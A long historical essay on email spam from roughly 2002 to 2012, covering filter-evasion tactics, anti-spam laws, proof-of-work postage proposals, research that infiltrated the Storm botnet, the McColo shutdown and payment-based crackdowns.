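Spammers first tried to hide their words. Misspelling worked against fixed rules but tended to backfire against learning filters, because ordinary mail rarely contains "V1agra" and the filter soon gave it a worse score than the correct spelling. Breaking words up with spaces or full stops left fragments such as "th" and "ke", which are also rare in ordinary mail. Some spammers put the whole message in a picture. In 2002 Graham found these easy to catch, because the code for displaying a picture was common in spam and the filter could still read the headers and web links.

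Spammers kept disguising their messages anyway. According to notes hosted by the Apache Software Foundation, Geoff Hulten of Microsoft gave a talk in 2004 comparing two samples of spam sent about a year apart to users of Hotmail, Microsoft's free mail service. The average message had 1.33 disguises in 2003 and 1.73 in 2004. Graham-Cumming had predicted that spam would become simpler as learning filters spread. In *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (2004), he reported that this was happening, but more slowly than he had expected.

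Other spammers left the sales pitch unchanged and added innocent words to outweigh it, a tactic known as Bayesian poisoning. Graham thought it would fail because neutral words would not be among the fifteen the filter uses to score a message. The words that count most towards a message being legitimate are the names of the recipient's friends and terms from their work, which a spammer can't know.

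One strange form of padding was chopped-up literature, which Brunton calls litspam. He traced one two-sentence message to four works, including a fairy tale by George MacDonald and Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Lost World*. Novels made better padding than dictionaries because they are full of words people use, while most words picked from a dictionary are so rare that a filter has no evidence about them. Many of these messages had no link and sold nothing, and Brunton interprets them as tests of what would get through. Deleting one in the ordinary way taught the filter that it was wanted mail, while marking it as spam taught the filter to treat words like "laughed" as signs of spam, which could later cause false positives.

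People disagreed about whether poisoning worked, and Graham-Cumming noticed that their views matched their commercial interests. Companies that sold other kinds of filter said it worked, while those who favoured Bayesian filters said it didn't. His own tests in 2004 supported the Bayesian side. When he added random words to a small spam message, only 0.04 percent of the altered copies got through.

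*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how well spammers could get past a filter by adding words to their messages. Lowd and Meek trained one shared filter on 500,000 messages labelled by users of Microsoft's Hotmail, and tested it on 10,000 later ones. Adding random dictionary words made spam look more like spam, because so many spammers were already doing it. Common English words helped a little, but a spammer needed around 900 or more to get half of the blocked messages through. With words that are common in news articles and rare in spam, 112 were enough to get the same share through. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only about 30 words, after about 62,000 tests.

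These results are worse for the defenders than expected from Graham's argument, but they come from the kind of filter he had warned about, in which all users share the same word scores. Lowd and Meek also set the filter to allow 10 percent false positives, partly because users had mislabelled some of the mail, so the exact figures may not carry over to other filters. The worst attack cut the amount of spam that the filter blocked by 87 percent, but after it was retrained on examples of the padded messages, it blocked slightly more than before. Lowd and Meek called the retraining experiment preliminary, and hoped that defenders could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

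Graham-Cumming reviewed the evidence in 2006 and concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". He had devised and tested an attack that flooded a filter with one-word spam messages to dilute its statistics, and it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 real ones delivered. He was more concerned about attacks in which the spammer learns what got through, and recommended blocking anything that might reveal this, such as pictures that load from the sender's server when the recipient opens the message.

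Padding was also weak because people could see it. Lowd and Meek suggested that a spammer might use a language model to turn a list of good words into plausible sentences, which became cheap and easy only with the LLMs of the 2020s.

Graham expected a much simpler approach to win. He predicted that the spam of the future would be a line or two of neutral text and a link, such as "Check out this site." Of roughly 1,750 spam messages he received in the month to 10 January 2003, four got past his filter. In one of them, the sender claimed to have finished a homepage and asked him to look at it, and the page advertised pornography. The words of such a message give a filter almost nothing to learn from, so it has to classify the message by its link and where it came from.

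### Filters and the businesslike spammer

Graham thought filters would hurt the most respectable spammers first. These companies used their real names and claimed that recipients had agreed to get their mail, usually through a clause buried in another firm's terms of service. State laws led them to include a notice about how to unsubscribe, which is standard text that filters learn quickly. He predicted that these companies would either go out of business or start hiding who they were, leaving only "real outlaws".

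Brunton argues that this is what happened. In his account, filters and new American laws together wiped out the marketers who pitched cheap goods to everyone in a straightforward way. Fewer messages got through, so each one that did had to earn more, and stealing a password or a card number paid far better than selling a bottle of pills. That left more resourceful criminals, who also found ways to send much more mail.

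The available figures on what spam advertised only partly support this. In *Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale*, Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite examined a sample of the spam that Hotmail users received between April and June 2003, before most people had learning filters. About 30 percent advertised things that required a business in the United States, such as insurance and loans. Another 32 percent advertised goods that sellers could post from a nearby country, such as Viagra, and 38 percent advertised things that anyone could sell from anywhere, including pornography, software and scams. So a large part of the trade could already operate beyond the reach of American law.

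Graham had expected filters to be "deadly" for mortgage spam, because he thought nobody could sell a mortgage without words like "rate" and "borrow". But *The Deadly Duo* (ClickZ, 2004) gives figures from the filtering company Brightmail showing that financial offers made up 18 percent of spam in April 2004, second to products at 23 percent. Scams and fraud together made up 12 percent. These figures are early, because learning filters were still reaching the main mail programs, and Microsoft Outlook lagged behind the others.

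Most spam was still advertising in 2009. *An Analyst Review of Hotmail Anti-Spam Technology* (2010), by the market research firm Radicati Group, classed 67 percent of 2009 spam as commercial advertising and 12 percent as illicit advertising. Phishing, in which the sender poses as a trusted party to steal passwords or money, made up 11 percent, and other email fraud 7 percent. Together these two kinds of fraud made up 18 percent, up from 12 percent in the earlier study, but the two studies sorted messages differently, so the rise may mean little.

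These figures count messages, not income, and don't show who sent them. An advertisement for counterfeit pills sent from a hijacked computer is still an advertisement. Brunton may therefore be right that businesses operating under their own names largely gave up spamming, but he may go too far in suggesting that theft replaced selling. It's also hard to know how much of the change filters caused, because blocklists, prosecutions and the worms that gave spammers control of home computers all arrived at about the same time. Some marketers may also have started asking for permission to send email.

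Graham's larger hope was that spammers would stop sending mail that nobody saw, but they did not. When asked whether they would send more to make up for the filters, he had answered that "Spammers already operate at capacity". Hijacked computers gave them much more capacity at very little cost. By April 2004, spam was 64 percent of the mail that Brightmail handled.

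## 2003 to 2005: fears for email, spam laws and proposals to charge senders

In June 2003 Orson Swindle, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, suggested at a congressional hearing that spam was about to kill email. That month the Pew Internet & American Life Project, a research group, surveyed 2,200 American adults by telephone, including 1,380 internet users, about how spam affected them. Fallows (2003) reported the results in *Spam: How It Is Hurting Email and Degrading Life on the Internet*.

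Of the email users, 52 percent said spam had made them trust email less, and 25 percent said they used it less, including about 15 percent of all email users who said spam had cut their use in a big way. Thirty percent worried that their own filters would block mail they wanted, and 23 percent that other people's filters would block mail they sent. Yet 59 percent called spam annoying but not a big problem, and only 27 percent called it a big one. Users usually responded by deleting spam, as Mark Crispin had thought of doing in 1978.

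Pew repeated the questions three times, and the results appear in Pew Research Center's *Email users get more spam* (2005) and *Spam 2007* (2007).

| Survey | Trust email less because of spam | Use email less because of spam |
|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | 52% | 25% |
| February 2004 | 62% | 29% |
| January to February 2005 | 53% | 22% |
| February to March 2007 | 55% | 19% |

The fears peaked in early 2004 and then eased, although spam was still growing. The filtering company MessageLabs found that spam rose from 40 percent of email in 2003 to 73 percent in 2004, which means the amount of spam grew about fourfold if the amount of wanted mail stayed the same. But when Pew asked people in early 2005 about their personal accounts, 28 percent said they were getting more spam than a year before and 22 percent said less. Better filters probably explain most of the difference between the two findings,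 though Pew also thought people might have become better at avoiding spam.

People kept using email even though their trust in it didn't recover. In February 2003, 91 percent of American internet users had email, and the figure was the same four years later. The quarter who said they had cut back were reporting their own habits, which people often misjudge. In 2003 Fallows guessed that almost half of all email was junk. The share is roughly the same today, though the number of spam messages sent each day has grown about tenfold.

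### State laws, a federal law and a European one

By 2003, 36 American states had passed laws against spam. Of these, 22 required a label such as "ADV" in the subject line, so that filters could easily find advertisements, and 26 let recipients sue, according to the essay in Issues in Science and Technology. Delaware and California went furthest, with opt-in rules that banned unsolicited commercial email unless the recipient had agreed to receive it.

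California's ban was due to take effect on 1 January 2004, but the federal CAN-SPAM Act came into force that day and overrode it. *Preemption of State Spam Laws by the Federal CAN-SPAM Act* (Ford, 2005) describes the rules Congress chose instead. Under an opt-out rule, advertisers could email anyone until that person asked them to stop. Each message had to include a way to opt out and the sender's postal address. The Act banned forged headers, misleading subject lines, collecting addresses from web pages, and sending through other people's computers without permission. It also banned "dictionary attacks", in which a spammer works through a word list, sending mail to aardvark@, abacus@ and so on, in the hope that some of the addresses exist.

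The Act had no minimum quantity, so it covered even a single advertisement. But it applied only to messages whose "primary purpose" was commercial. Ford mentions a spammer who soon claimed that his message's primary purpose was to deliver a "Crazy USA State Law of the Week" and that the advertisement was secondary.

Opting out was also a burden for recipients. Fallows found they were unsure whether to click "remove me", since doing so might only confirm to a spammer that someone read mail at that address. The Act let government agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers sue, but not recipients.

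Senator Ron Wyden, one of the sponsors, argued that email crosses state borders freely and that a patchwork of state rules made no sense. Ford thought Congress cared mainly about the trouble that inconsistent laws caused for legitimate advertisers, and regretted that states could no longer experiment. The override had one exception, for state laws against falsity or deception in commercial email. Many people in the industry assumed that no part of the state laws survived, but Ford argued that this exception preserved some of their most useful provisions. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology presents the episode as a warning for state laws on AI.

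The European Union had taken the opposite approach in its 2002 directive on privacy and electronic communications, which required member states to ban marketing email to individuals without their prior consent. A company that got a customer's address through a sale could still advertise its own similar products if it offered an easy way to refuse each time. Member states could decide how far to protect business addresses. The rule did little about mail from outside the EU, and Ford notes that the United States was still the largest source of the world's spam.

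American law already contained a much stricter model. In 1991 Congress had banned unsolicited advertising by fax and let recipients sue for $500 per message. A trial judge ruled against the ban in a case that Missouri brought against American Blast Fax, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2003, finding that the government had a substantial interest in stopping advertisers from shifting their costs to recipients.

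Ford pointed out that the same argument applies to email. It applies less well there, because a junk fax uses up the recipient's paper and ties up the phone line, while a junk email takes only a second or two of the recipient's time. Fax senders are also much easier to find, because a fax travels over a phone line that somebody pays for. Still, the ruling makes it hard to argue that the American constitution required Congress to choose an opt-out rule.

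### What the American law changed

Early figures supported the law's critics. In the week it took effect, the filtering company Postini classed 84.9 percent of the mail it handled as spam, a new high. Seven months later, another company, MX Logic, examined 250,000 spam messages and found that 1 percent complied with the law. For 2004 as a whole, it reported that 97 percent of spam broke the law.

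These numbers count against the law, but they also weaken the usual complaint that Congress should have banned spam outright. If 97 percent of spam was already illegal, a ban would have outlawed at most the other 3 percent. A consent rule would have mattered a great deal to companies that obey the law and spared people a lot of unsubscribing, but it would not have affected senders who were already forging headers.

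Enforcement was weak partly because Congress wrote the Act to give the FTC new powers but no extra money or staff to use them. The FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) records that by December 2005 the agency had brought 20 cases, and the Justice Department, the states and internet providers had brought more than 30 others. Jim Cashel, an intellectual-property lawyer, told the column *The Web* (2005) that the FTC should do more or Congress should consider letting citizens sue.

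Private suits would probably have helped less than their supporters hoped. Before 2004 recipients could sue in 26 states, and spam kept growing. Anyone who sues has to find the spammer, prove that he is legally responsible and collect the money. The FTC described these three difficulties after more than 60 spam cases. Big internet providers could sometimes overcome them, and EarthLink's efforts led to a $15.4 million judgment against one group of spammers, but an individual recipient would have struggled even to find the spammer.

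Spammers abroad were hard to pursue, and AOL reported a 10 percent rise in spam from overseas in 2004. Spammers also hid their identities by registering domains under false names, operating through layers of companies and sending mail through strangers' computers. In January 2004 the MyDoom worm installed its own mail server on the machines it infected, so an investigator who traced a message to its source would find another victim. For the same reason, spam that seemed to come from the United States may often have been sent by someone in another country.

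The FTC's report to Congress was optimistic. It said that spam volume had begun to level off, less spam was reaching inboxes, and most legitimate marketers were following the rules. Compliance by these marketers was the law's clearest success, but they had never been the main problem. Although the agency had an obvious interest in reporting progress, it credited better filters for the cleaner inboxes. Mark (2005) wrote in Internet News that the FTC admitted filtering might explain the decline better than the law did. The improvement didn't last. In Pew's 2007 survey, 37 percent of email users said they were getting more spam in their personal accounts, and only 10 percent said they were getting less.

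Ford mentioned another way to find somebody responsible. Most spam sells something and the buyer usually pays by card, so investigators can follow the payment to the merchant even when they can't find the sender. He doubted that it would be politically or practically feasible to make card companies check whether their merchants used spam.

### Proposals to make sending cost something

Another approach, if investigators couldn't find spammers, was to make spam unprofitable. In January 2004 Bill Gates, the chairman of Microsoft, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that "Two years from now, spam will be solved". According to CBS News' *Gates*, he described three methods. A stranger could have to solve a puzzle that only a human can do, or the stranger's computer could have to do a calculation that would take too much computing power to repeat for a mass mailing. Gates preferred the third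 method, in which each person would set a price for mail from strangers and collect it only if the message turned out to be unwanted, so a long-lost relative would pay nothing.

Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam* reported that a Microsoft spokesman soon softened Gates's forecast, saying spam would be "almost an afterthought". The original forecast was wrong. The softer one proved more accurate, because filters did reduce spam to a small nuisance for most people, but the payments Gates expected to dominate played no part in that.

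Proposals to charge senders real money for each email never got far. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, remarked that almost nobody liked the idea except those hoping to collect a handling fee. It would have needed a payment system covering every mail server in the world, and spammers who hijacked a computer would have spent its owner's money.

Dwork and Naor (1992) had already proposed such a calculation in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, which begins with the 241 messages that one of them found after a short holiday. They didn't want a note between friends to cost as much as a stamp, because people would then use email too little. Instead, the sender's computer would do a few seconds of work on each message.

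The puzzle must be moderately hard to solve and very easy to check, and solving a thousand must take about a thousand times as long as solving one. Their simplest example uses square roots in arithmetic modulo a large prime number p, where only the remainder after dividing by p counts. Finding a number whose square leaves a given remainder takes at least about log p multiplications, or roughly a thousand for a prime of 1,024 binary digits, while checking the answer takes one. The program derives the puzzle from the message, the time and the recipient's address, so a spammer can't reuse one answer for a million people. At ten seconds per puzzle, a computer could send at most 8,640 messages a day.

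Dwork and Naor saw that this would also stop wanted bulk mail, such as a conference's call for papers. They suggested a central authority with a secret shortcut to the puzzle, which would stamp such mailings for a fee. Recipients could also keep a list of frequent correspondents who wouldn't have to solve the puzzle.

Adam Back's Hashcash, which he devised independently in 1997, needed no central authority. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address and the date with a number, and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled string of digits. It keeps changing the number until the string begins with enough zeros, because the only known method is trial and error. Getting twenty binary zeros takes about a million attempts on average, but the recipient can check the answer by running the hash function once.

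### What price would stop a spammer?

Ben Laurie, a programmer, and Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out how hard the puzzle would have to be, starting with the volume of legitimate mail. In mid-2004 the world sent about 72 billion messages a day, of which 65 percent were spam. That left about 25 billion legitimate messages, or roughly 100 for each of the 260 million computers on the internet. About 40 percent of these came from mailing lists, which they exempted because a list can't solve a separate puzzle for every subscriber. The average computer would therefore have to solve about 60 puzzles a day.

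They then considered a spammer who buys his own equipment. A $500 computer that lasts a thousand days costs 50 cents a day, and electricity and an internet connection bring this to about $1. If he runs 100 machines and wants to make a profit of $100 a day, each machine has to bring in $2 a day.

Spammers at the time charged around 0.005 cents per message, so each machine would have to send 40,000 messages a day. A puzzle that took 2.2 seconds per message would prevent that. But scarcity would let spammers charge more. They had once charged 0.1 cents, and at that price an advertiser who made one sale per 33,000 messages would pay about $33 per sale. Some advertisers would still pay that, since a mortgage lead was worth $50. At 0.1 cents, a machine would need to send only 2,000 messages a day, and the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to prevent that.

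The average honest computer sent 60 messages a day, far fewer than 2,000. However, spammers would buy fast machines, and even the fairest puzzles then available took four times as long on the slowest computers as on the fastest. Someone with a slow machine could therefore send only about 500 messages a day, roughly eight times the average.

The second calculation is more damaging, because it assumes that spammers use hijacked computers. Laurie and Clayton supposed that spammers controlled a million of them. To keep up the spam of June 2004, each machine would have to send 47,000 messages a day. That was plausible, since the hijacked machines that one large British provider had detected were already sending 21,000. To cut spam to 1 percent of wanted mail, the puzzle would have to limit each machine to 250 messages a day, which means 346 seconds, or nearly six minutes, of computing per message.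 Someone who wrote twenty emails would need almost two hours of computing to send them.

The thief pays almost nothing for this because the owner of the hijacked computer pays for the electricity. A program that works on puzzles only when the machine is otherwise idle would be very hard to notice.

Honest senders also vary a great deal. Laurie and Clayton looked at one weekday's mail from about 50,000 customers of the British provider. Of the sending machines, 93.5 percent sent fewer than 60 messages, but a few sent far more. The 346-second puzzle would have stopped 1.56 percent of customers from sending their normal mail, and the 43-second puzzle 0.62 percent. Counting by the hour, they found that the harder puzzle would have inconvenienced 13 percent of users and the easier one 5 percent. These shares are higher because a spammer's machine works all night, while many people switch theirs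 on just before they write.

A busy online shop would fare worst. To send 10,000 order confirmations a day, it would need five computers working around the clock if each puzzle took 43 seconds, or 40 if each took 346 seconds, while the spammer has a million machines for free.

The first version of the paper exaggerated the case against proof of work. Ted Wobber of Microsoft found a tenfold error in its calculation about spammers who buy their machines, and the corrected figures, given above, are more favorable to proof of work. The error did not affect the argument about stolen machines.

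### Replies from the puzzle's defenders

In *Proof-of-work analysis*, Back (2004) answered that senders should have to solve a puzzle only when they write to someone for the first time. Most mail passes between people who already write to each other, so senders could tolerate a much harder puzzle. Spammers would have to solve one for every message because almost nobody replies to them. Back admitted that online shops, which are always writing to new customers, "present a problem for the whole approach", and thought they might buy more servers and pass on the cost. He also expected spam to continue in a more targeted form. People still get plenty of paper junk mail, which costs far more to send.

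Laurie replied that such schemes might well change the figures but brought many complications, and that proof of work "cannot be a complete solution in itself". This claim was well supported but narrower than the paper's title suggests.

In September Back argued instead that puzzles would slow even a stolen computer. Over a typical home connection, a hijacked machine could send about 25 separate messages a second, or reach 700 people a second by addressing each message to a hundred. A Hashcash stamp of twenty zeros took a fast computer half a second, which would limit the same machine to two recipients a second. But that is still 172,800 a day, and Laurie and Clayton's spammers needed only 47,000 from each machine. A stamp hard enough to stop them would again be a problem for slow computers and busy shops. Back's better point was that nobody knew what it cost spammers to keep control of so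 many machines as owners cleaned them and providers cut them off.

Other defenders wanted suspicious senders to do more computing work. Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, proposed setting the difficulty of each puzzle by the sender's record. In their simpler version, a computer that had never sent mail before would face 350-second puzzles for its first 14 messages, about 80 minutes of work in all. If the filters found no spam among them, the puzzles would drop to 10 seconds, but one spam message would put them back to 350. Giving new senders harder puzzles was quite reasonable, since about 95 percent of the mail from previously unseen addresses was junk or worse. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, similarly suggested requiring a puzzle only for messages that a filter already suspects.

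John Levine, who chronicled blocklists, argued in *Another try at proof-of-work e-postage* (2006) that spammers would get around this because they had many more hijacked machines than they used at any one time. Spammers could look up which machines had good records, send from those, and ruin the reputations of the innocent owners, who would then complain to their providers.

These schemes also assume a filter that can recognise spam reliably. Liu and Camp assumed one that caught 98 or 99 percent of spam with 1 percent false positives. A mail server with such a filter could refuse the spam itself, so the puzzle adds much less than it first appears to. It mainly slows down new senders until the filter has seen enough of their mail.

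Back had meanwhile found a modest use for Hashcash. Spam filters could count a valid stamp in a message's favour, which helped them avoid false positives, without having to reject mail that lacked one. Hashcash remained a minor aid, and the big providers never required it. When someone on a network operators' mailing list proposed a similar scheme in August 2025, Levine replied that Dwork and Naor had thought of it in 1992 and called it a clever idea that "doesn't work in practice".

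## 2005 to 2012: how spam made money and where it could be stopped

The dispute over puzzles depended on how much spammers spent to send mail and how much they earned from it, and nobody knew either figure. Between 2008 and 2012, several teams of computer scientists, many of them at the University of California, San Diego, measured these by infiltrating spammers' networks and buying their goods.

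By 2005 spamming had split into separate trades. Blocklists had pushed spammers off open relays and onto botnets, networks of hijacked computers under one operator's control. Some operators sent their own spam and others rented out their machines. Affiliate programmes sold the goods. An affiliate, often a spammer, brought customers to a shop's website and earned a commission of 30 to 50 percent on their purchases. The programme designed the site, took the payments and arranged delivery. This arrangement had dominated the trade since at least 2005, according to *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012).

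In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed one sale from start to finish. On 27 October 2010, a botnet called Grum sent an email advertising Viagra. Its link led to a domain registered through a Russian company nine days earlier. The domain's name server was in China, the shop's web server was in Brazil, and the payment page's server was in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and ten days later the order arrived from Chennai, India.

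### The spammer's sum

Whether such a campaign pays depends on a short calculation:

profit = (messages sent × share delivered × purchase rate × income per sale) − (messages sent × cost per message)

The number of messages multiplies both income and cost, so it doesn't affect whether spam is profitable. A spammer breaks even when the cost of a message equals the share delivered × the purchase rate × the income per sale. If a message costs less than that, sending more increases the profit, so the spammer has little reason to stop.

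Spammers and affiliate programmes advertised the price of sending and the size of the commissions, but the purchase rate was much harder for outsiders to learn. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) concluded that the best way to measure spam was "to be a spammer", and they found a way to do this without sending people any spam they would not have received anyway.

### What one botnet earned

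The researchers chose Storm, a botnet that divided its hijacked computers into workers and proxies. Workers sent the mail. Proxies, which other machines on the internet could connect to directly, relayed orders from a few master servers to the workers and sent reports back. The researchers infected eight of their own machines, let Storm make them proxies, and placed software between these machines and the rest of the network.

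This software altered the orders on their way to the workers. It replaced the links in the emails with links to harmless copies of Storm's websites, and it added the researchers' test accounts to the mailing lists so they could see which messages got past the filters. It also deleted those accounts from the workers' reports so Storm's operators wouldn't notice. The researchers argued that they only reduced harm, since without them the same people would have received the same spam with dangerous links.

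One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. The other two, disguised as an electronic postcard and an April Fool joke, tried to get people to install Storm.

| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the workers tried to send | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
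| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |

In 26 days the pharmacy campaign produced one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages. The 28 attempted orders totaled $2,731.88, or about $98 each, and all but one were for male-enhancement products. The researchers took no money. They showed an error page to anyone who clicked "Checkout" and assumed that person would have paid.

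Mail servers accepted 23.8 percent of the messages, and one in 2.95 million of the accepted messages led to a purchase. If the affiliate kept half of each $98 order, it earned about $49 per sale. Multiplying these three figures gives a break-even cost of $3.93 per million messages sent.

Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million emails, about the same rate as the spammer in Graham's example from 2002. At that price the campaign would have cost more than $25,000 and earned the affiliate less than $1,400. Because the campaign made only 28 sales, the true average could easily have been 19 or 40, which would put the break-even cost anywhere from about $2.70 to $5.60 per million. Repeat orders, which can make up 30 percent of a pharmacy's sales, would also raise the break-even cost, but neither adjustment comes close to closing the twentyfold gap between that cost and the price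 spammers charged.

Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, so somebody was presumably making money. Kanich and colleagues thought that Storm's operators were probably selling the pills themselves and paying only to maintain their software. Their evidence was that the pharmacy campaign used email addresses that Storm had harvested from infected computers, as did the campaigns to spread Storm. They estimated that they had seen about 1.5 percent of the network, which would put the whole pharmacy campaign's sales at around $7,000 a day. If it had run without a break, it would have brought in about $3.5 million a year, half of it for the affiliate. An IBM researcher had been widely quoted as saying that Storm's spam made "millions and millions of dollars every day".

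Filters held this income down. In the researchers' test accounts, about one pharmacy message in 760 got past the university's filter, which they had set to be slightly lenient. At Gmail it was about one in 15,000, and at Hotmail none arrived. If everyone had switched from a filter like the university's to one like Gmail's, and people had kept buying at the same rate from the spam they saw, the break-even cost would have fallen to about a twentieth of its level. Blocklists, which had earlier missed home computers that nobody had reported, had also improved. Of the 40,864 workers that sent back delivery reports, 81 percent appeared on one large list, and most of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive their orders.

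The two campaigns to spread Storm did far better than the pill campaign, with one infection for every 265,000 and 178,000 messages. About one visitor in twelve ran the program. The researchers estimated that such campaigns could add between 3,500 and 8,500 computers to the botnet each day. This partly answers Adam Back's question about what it cost spammers to replace the machines they lost, because they could use the botnet's own spam to infect new ones.

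### The McColo shutdown

Spammers could easily replace infected computers, but the servers that controlled them looked more vulnerable. McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, housed the control servers of six major botnets, as well as fake pharmacies and worse. Complaints to the company had achieved nothing. Brian Krebs, a reporter at the Washington Post, spent four months collecting evidence from security companies and took it to the two firms that connected McColo to the internet, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. McColo went offline on 11 November 2008, and hundreds of thousands of infected computers stopped receiving instructions.

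Spam fell almost at once after ISPs cut off McColo. Claburn (2008), in *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo*, reported an average of 11.9 spam messages a second over the following day, compared with 30.1 the month before. Other estimates of the fall ranged from 50 to 75 percent.

Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined the shutdown's effect at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam dropped sharply while ordinary mail stayed about the same. Messages to addresses that didn't exist, which had reached 900,000 on some days, fell to about 50,000. Messages caught by the provider's blocklist fell by more than spam as a whole. Much of the missing spam was therefore the kind that a blocklist could already refuse, so people whose provider relied on blocklists would have noticed a smaller improvement than the headlines suggested.

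The improvement was also brief. By 7 February 2009, Hines (2009) had concluded in *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* that attacking spam at its source worked, "but, seemingly, not for too long". The botnets had lost their servers in the shutdown, but other companies would rent them space. Still, one reporter and two network companies had greatly reduced spam worldwide for at least several weeks, for very little money.

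### Looking for the part that was hard to replace

Levchenko and colleagues wanted to know which part of the business spammers would find hardest to replace. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web links from spam, some of it from infected computers they monitored. Their software visited the websites and worked out which affiliate programme each belonged to. They studied sites selling medicines (including herbal remedies), imitation luxury goods and pirated software. Then they placed more than 100 orders and, with the help of the company that issued their Visa cards, identified the bank that collected each payment.

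Three banks handled the payments for more than 95 percent of these goods, weighted by how much spam advertised them. Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan accounted for more than 60 percent. The researchers could not order from every website, so they assumed that all the sites in a programme used the same bank, and found only two exceptions in their purchases. The 95 percent figure excludes phishing and other spam that had nothing to sell.

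Domain registration was concentrated too, with a single Russian company, NauNet, having registered almost 40 percent of the domains. But a spammer who lost a domain could buy another for under a dollar, and web hosting was available from $30 a month. A new bank account for card payments took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers. Over another four months of orders, the researchers saw many programmes change banks, but only one of the banks was new to them.

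In 2005 Ford doubted that anyone could get card companies to police their merchants. Levchenko and colleagues thought it could work if the pressure came from the buyers' banks. The merchants' banks were often in countries where selling the goods might not be illegal. But American card issuers could refuse certain kinds of payment to a short list of banks, which investigators could update with a small number of test purchases. Issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way. The researchers expected the politics to be difficult.

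### Cutting off card payments

In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods and raised its fines. Companies whose products spammers were copying also began to make test purchases and report the results to the card networks, which identified the merchant's bank and told it to act or risk a fine.

McCoy and colleagues tracked 40 affiliate programmes through this period, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling pirated software. Over about two years they placed 429 successful orders, which went through 30 banks. They also learned when companies had complained about particular merchant accounts, which usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. They compared what happened to programmes that lost an account after a complaint with what happened to those that lost one without a complaint.

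| After a merchant account stopped working | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Next order went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Next order went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced programmes to change banks, and the small rise in programmes that stopped taking orders could easily be due to chance. But changing banks was expensive. Banks that accepted risky merchants commonly held back 10 percent of the merchants' revenue for three to six months to cover refunds. A merchant who was thrown out would probably lose that money, which in many cases came to more than $1 million. A test purchase cost the complaining company a few tens of dollars.

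The effect was strongest on pirated software. From November 2011 one large software company complained about every programme selling its products, and about each new account they opened. After a complaint, 6 of 16 software accounts had no working replacement, compared with 8 of 44 that drew no complaint. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for pirated software. A week later the participant wrote that all the programmes had closed, which was a slight exaggeration, because at least two kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products and switching to other firms' software. Luck also helped the campaign, because a Latvian bank that several programmes used got caught up in an unrelated banking crisis at about the same time.

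Pharmacies held out better. There were more of them, they made more money, and the complaints against them were less thorough. Some telephoned new customers to verify them or demanded a photo of their identity card, which put off investigators but also buyers. One affiliate estimated that only a tenth of his orders were going through. Others replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent to give the brand's owner less to complain about. Many started lying to the card networks about what they sold. In 2010 nearly 90 percent of pharmacy payments carried the correct code for medicines, but by 2012 about 70 percent were recorded as something else, such as cosmetics or groceries. One programme that sold software took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. A few tried Bitcoin, by all accounts without success.

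### What spam cost everyone else

These studies also helped economists compare spam's revenue with its cost. Rao and Reiley estimated revenue at about $200 million a year, based on the work of researchers who had infiltrated spammers' operations. They estimated the cost at almost $20 billion by multiplying the number of spam messages that got past filters by the value of the time people spent dealing with them, then adding the cost of lost mail, extra servers and filtering services. This total was well below the $50 billion that others often cited, and they noted that it would have been much higher if companies had not already spent heavily on filters.

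The value they put on people's time drew the most criticism. Stop Junk Mail (2012), a campaigner's blog, ridiculed the idea that 22 seconds of deleting spam cost the American economy 15 cents, and asked what blowing one's nose cost. The estimate works out at about $25 an hour. Few people would have spent those seconds earning money, but spare time is worth something too, and people pay to avoid smaller annoyances. A fairer criticism is that nobody knows the right price for a few seconds of irritation, and a small change in that price changes the total by billions of dollars.

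The revenue figure is also uncertain. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), by an economist who had discussed the paper at a conference, put it at about $300 million. Kanich and colleagues had strongly warned other researchers against applying their purchase rates to other campaigns. The revenue figure also counts only what shops sold, so money stolen through phishing would have to be added. But the gap between cost and revenue is so wide that the basic conclusion holds. Even if the true cost were only a tenth of the estimate, it would still be ten times the revenue of $200 million.

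A ratio like that suggests that taking a little money from spammers could save everyone else a great deal, but it isn't enough to decide how much to spend on fighting spam, since some methods cost more than they save. Rao and Reiley put the price of sending spam at $20 to $50 per million messages and recommended raising spammers' costs at "key choke points", such as payment processing.

### Where the bottleneck went

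The method worked on other businesses that needed regular customers. Park (2016) found in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* that it could also hurt services that knock websites offline for a fee. All of these sellers had to take many payments from strangers, so they depended on a payment company that could cut them off.

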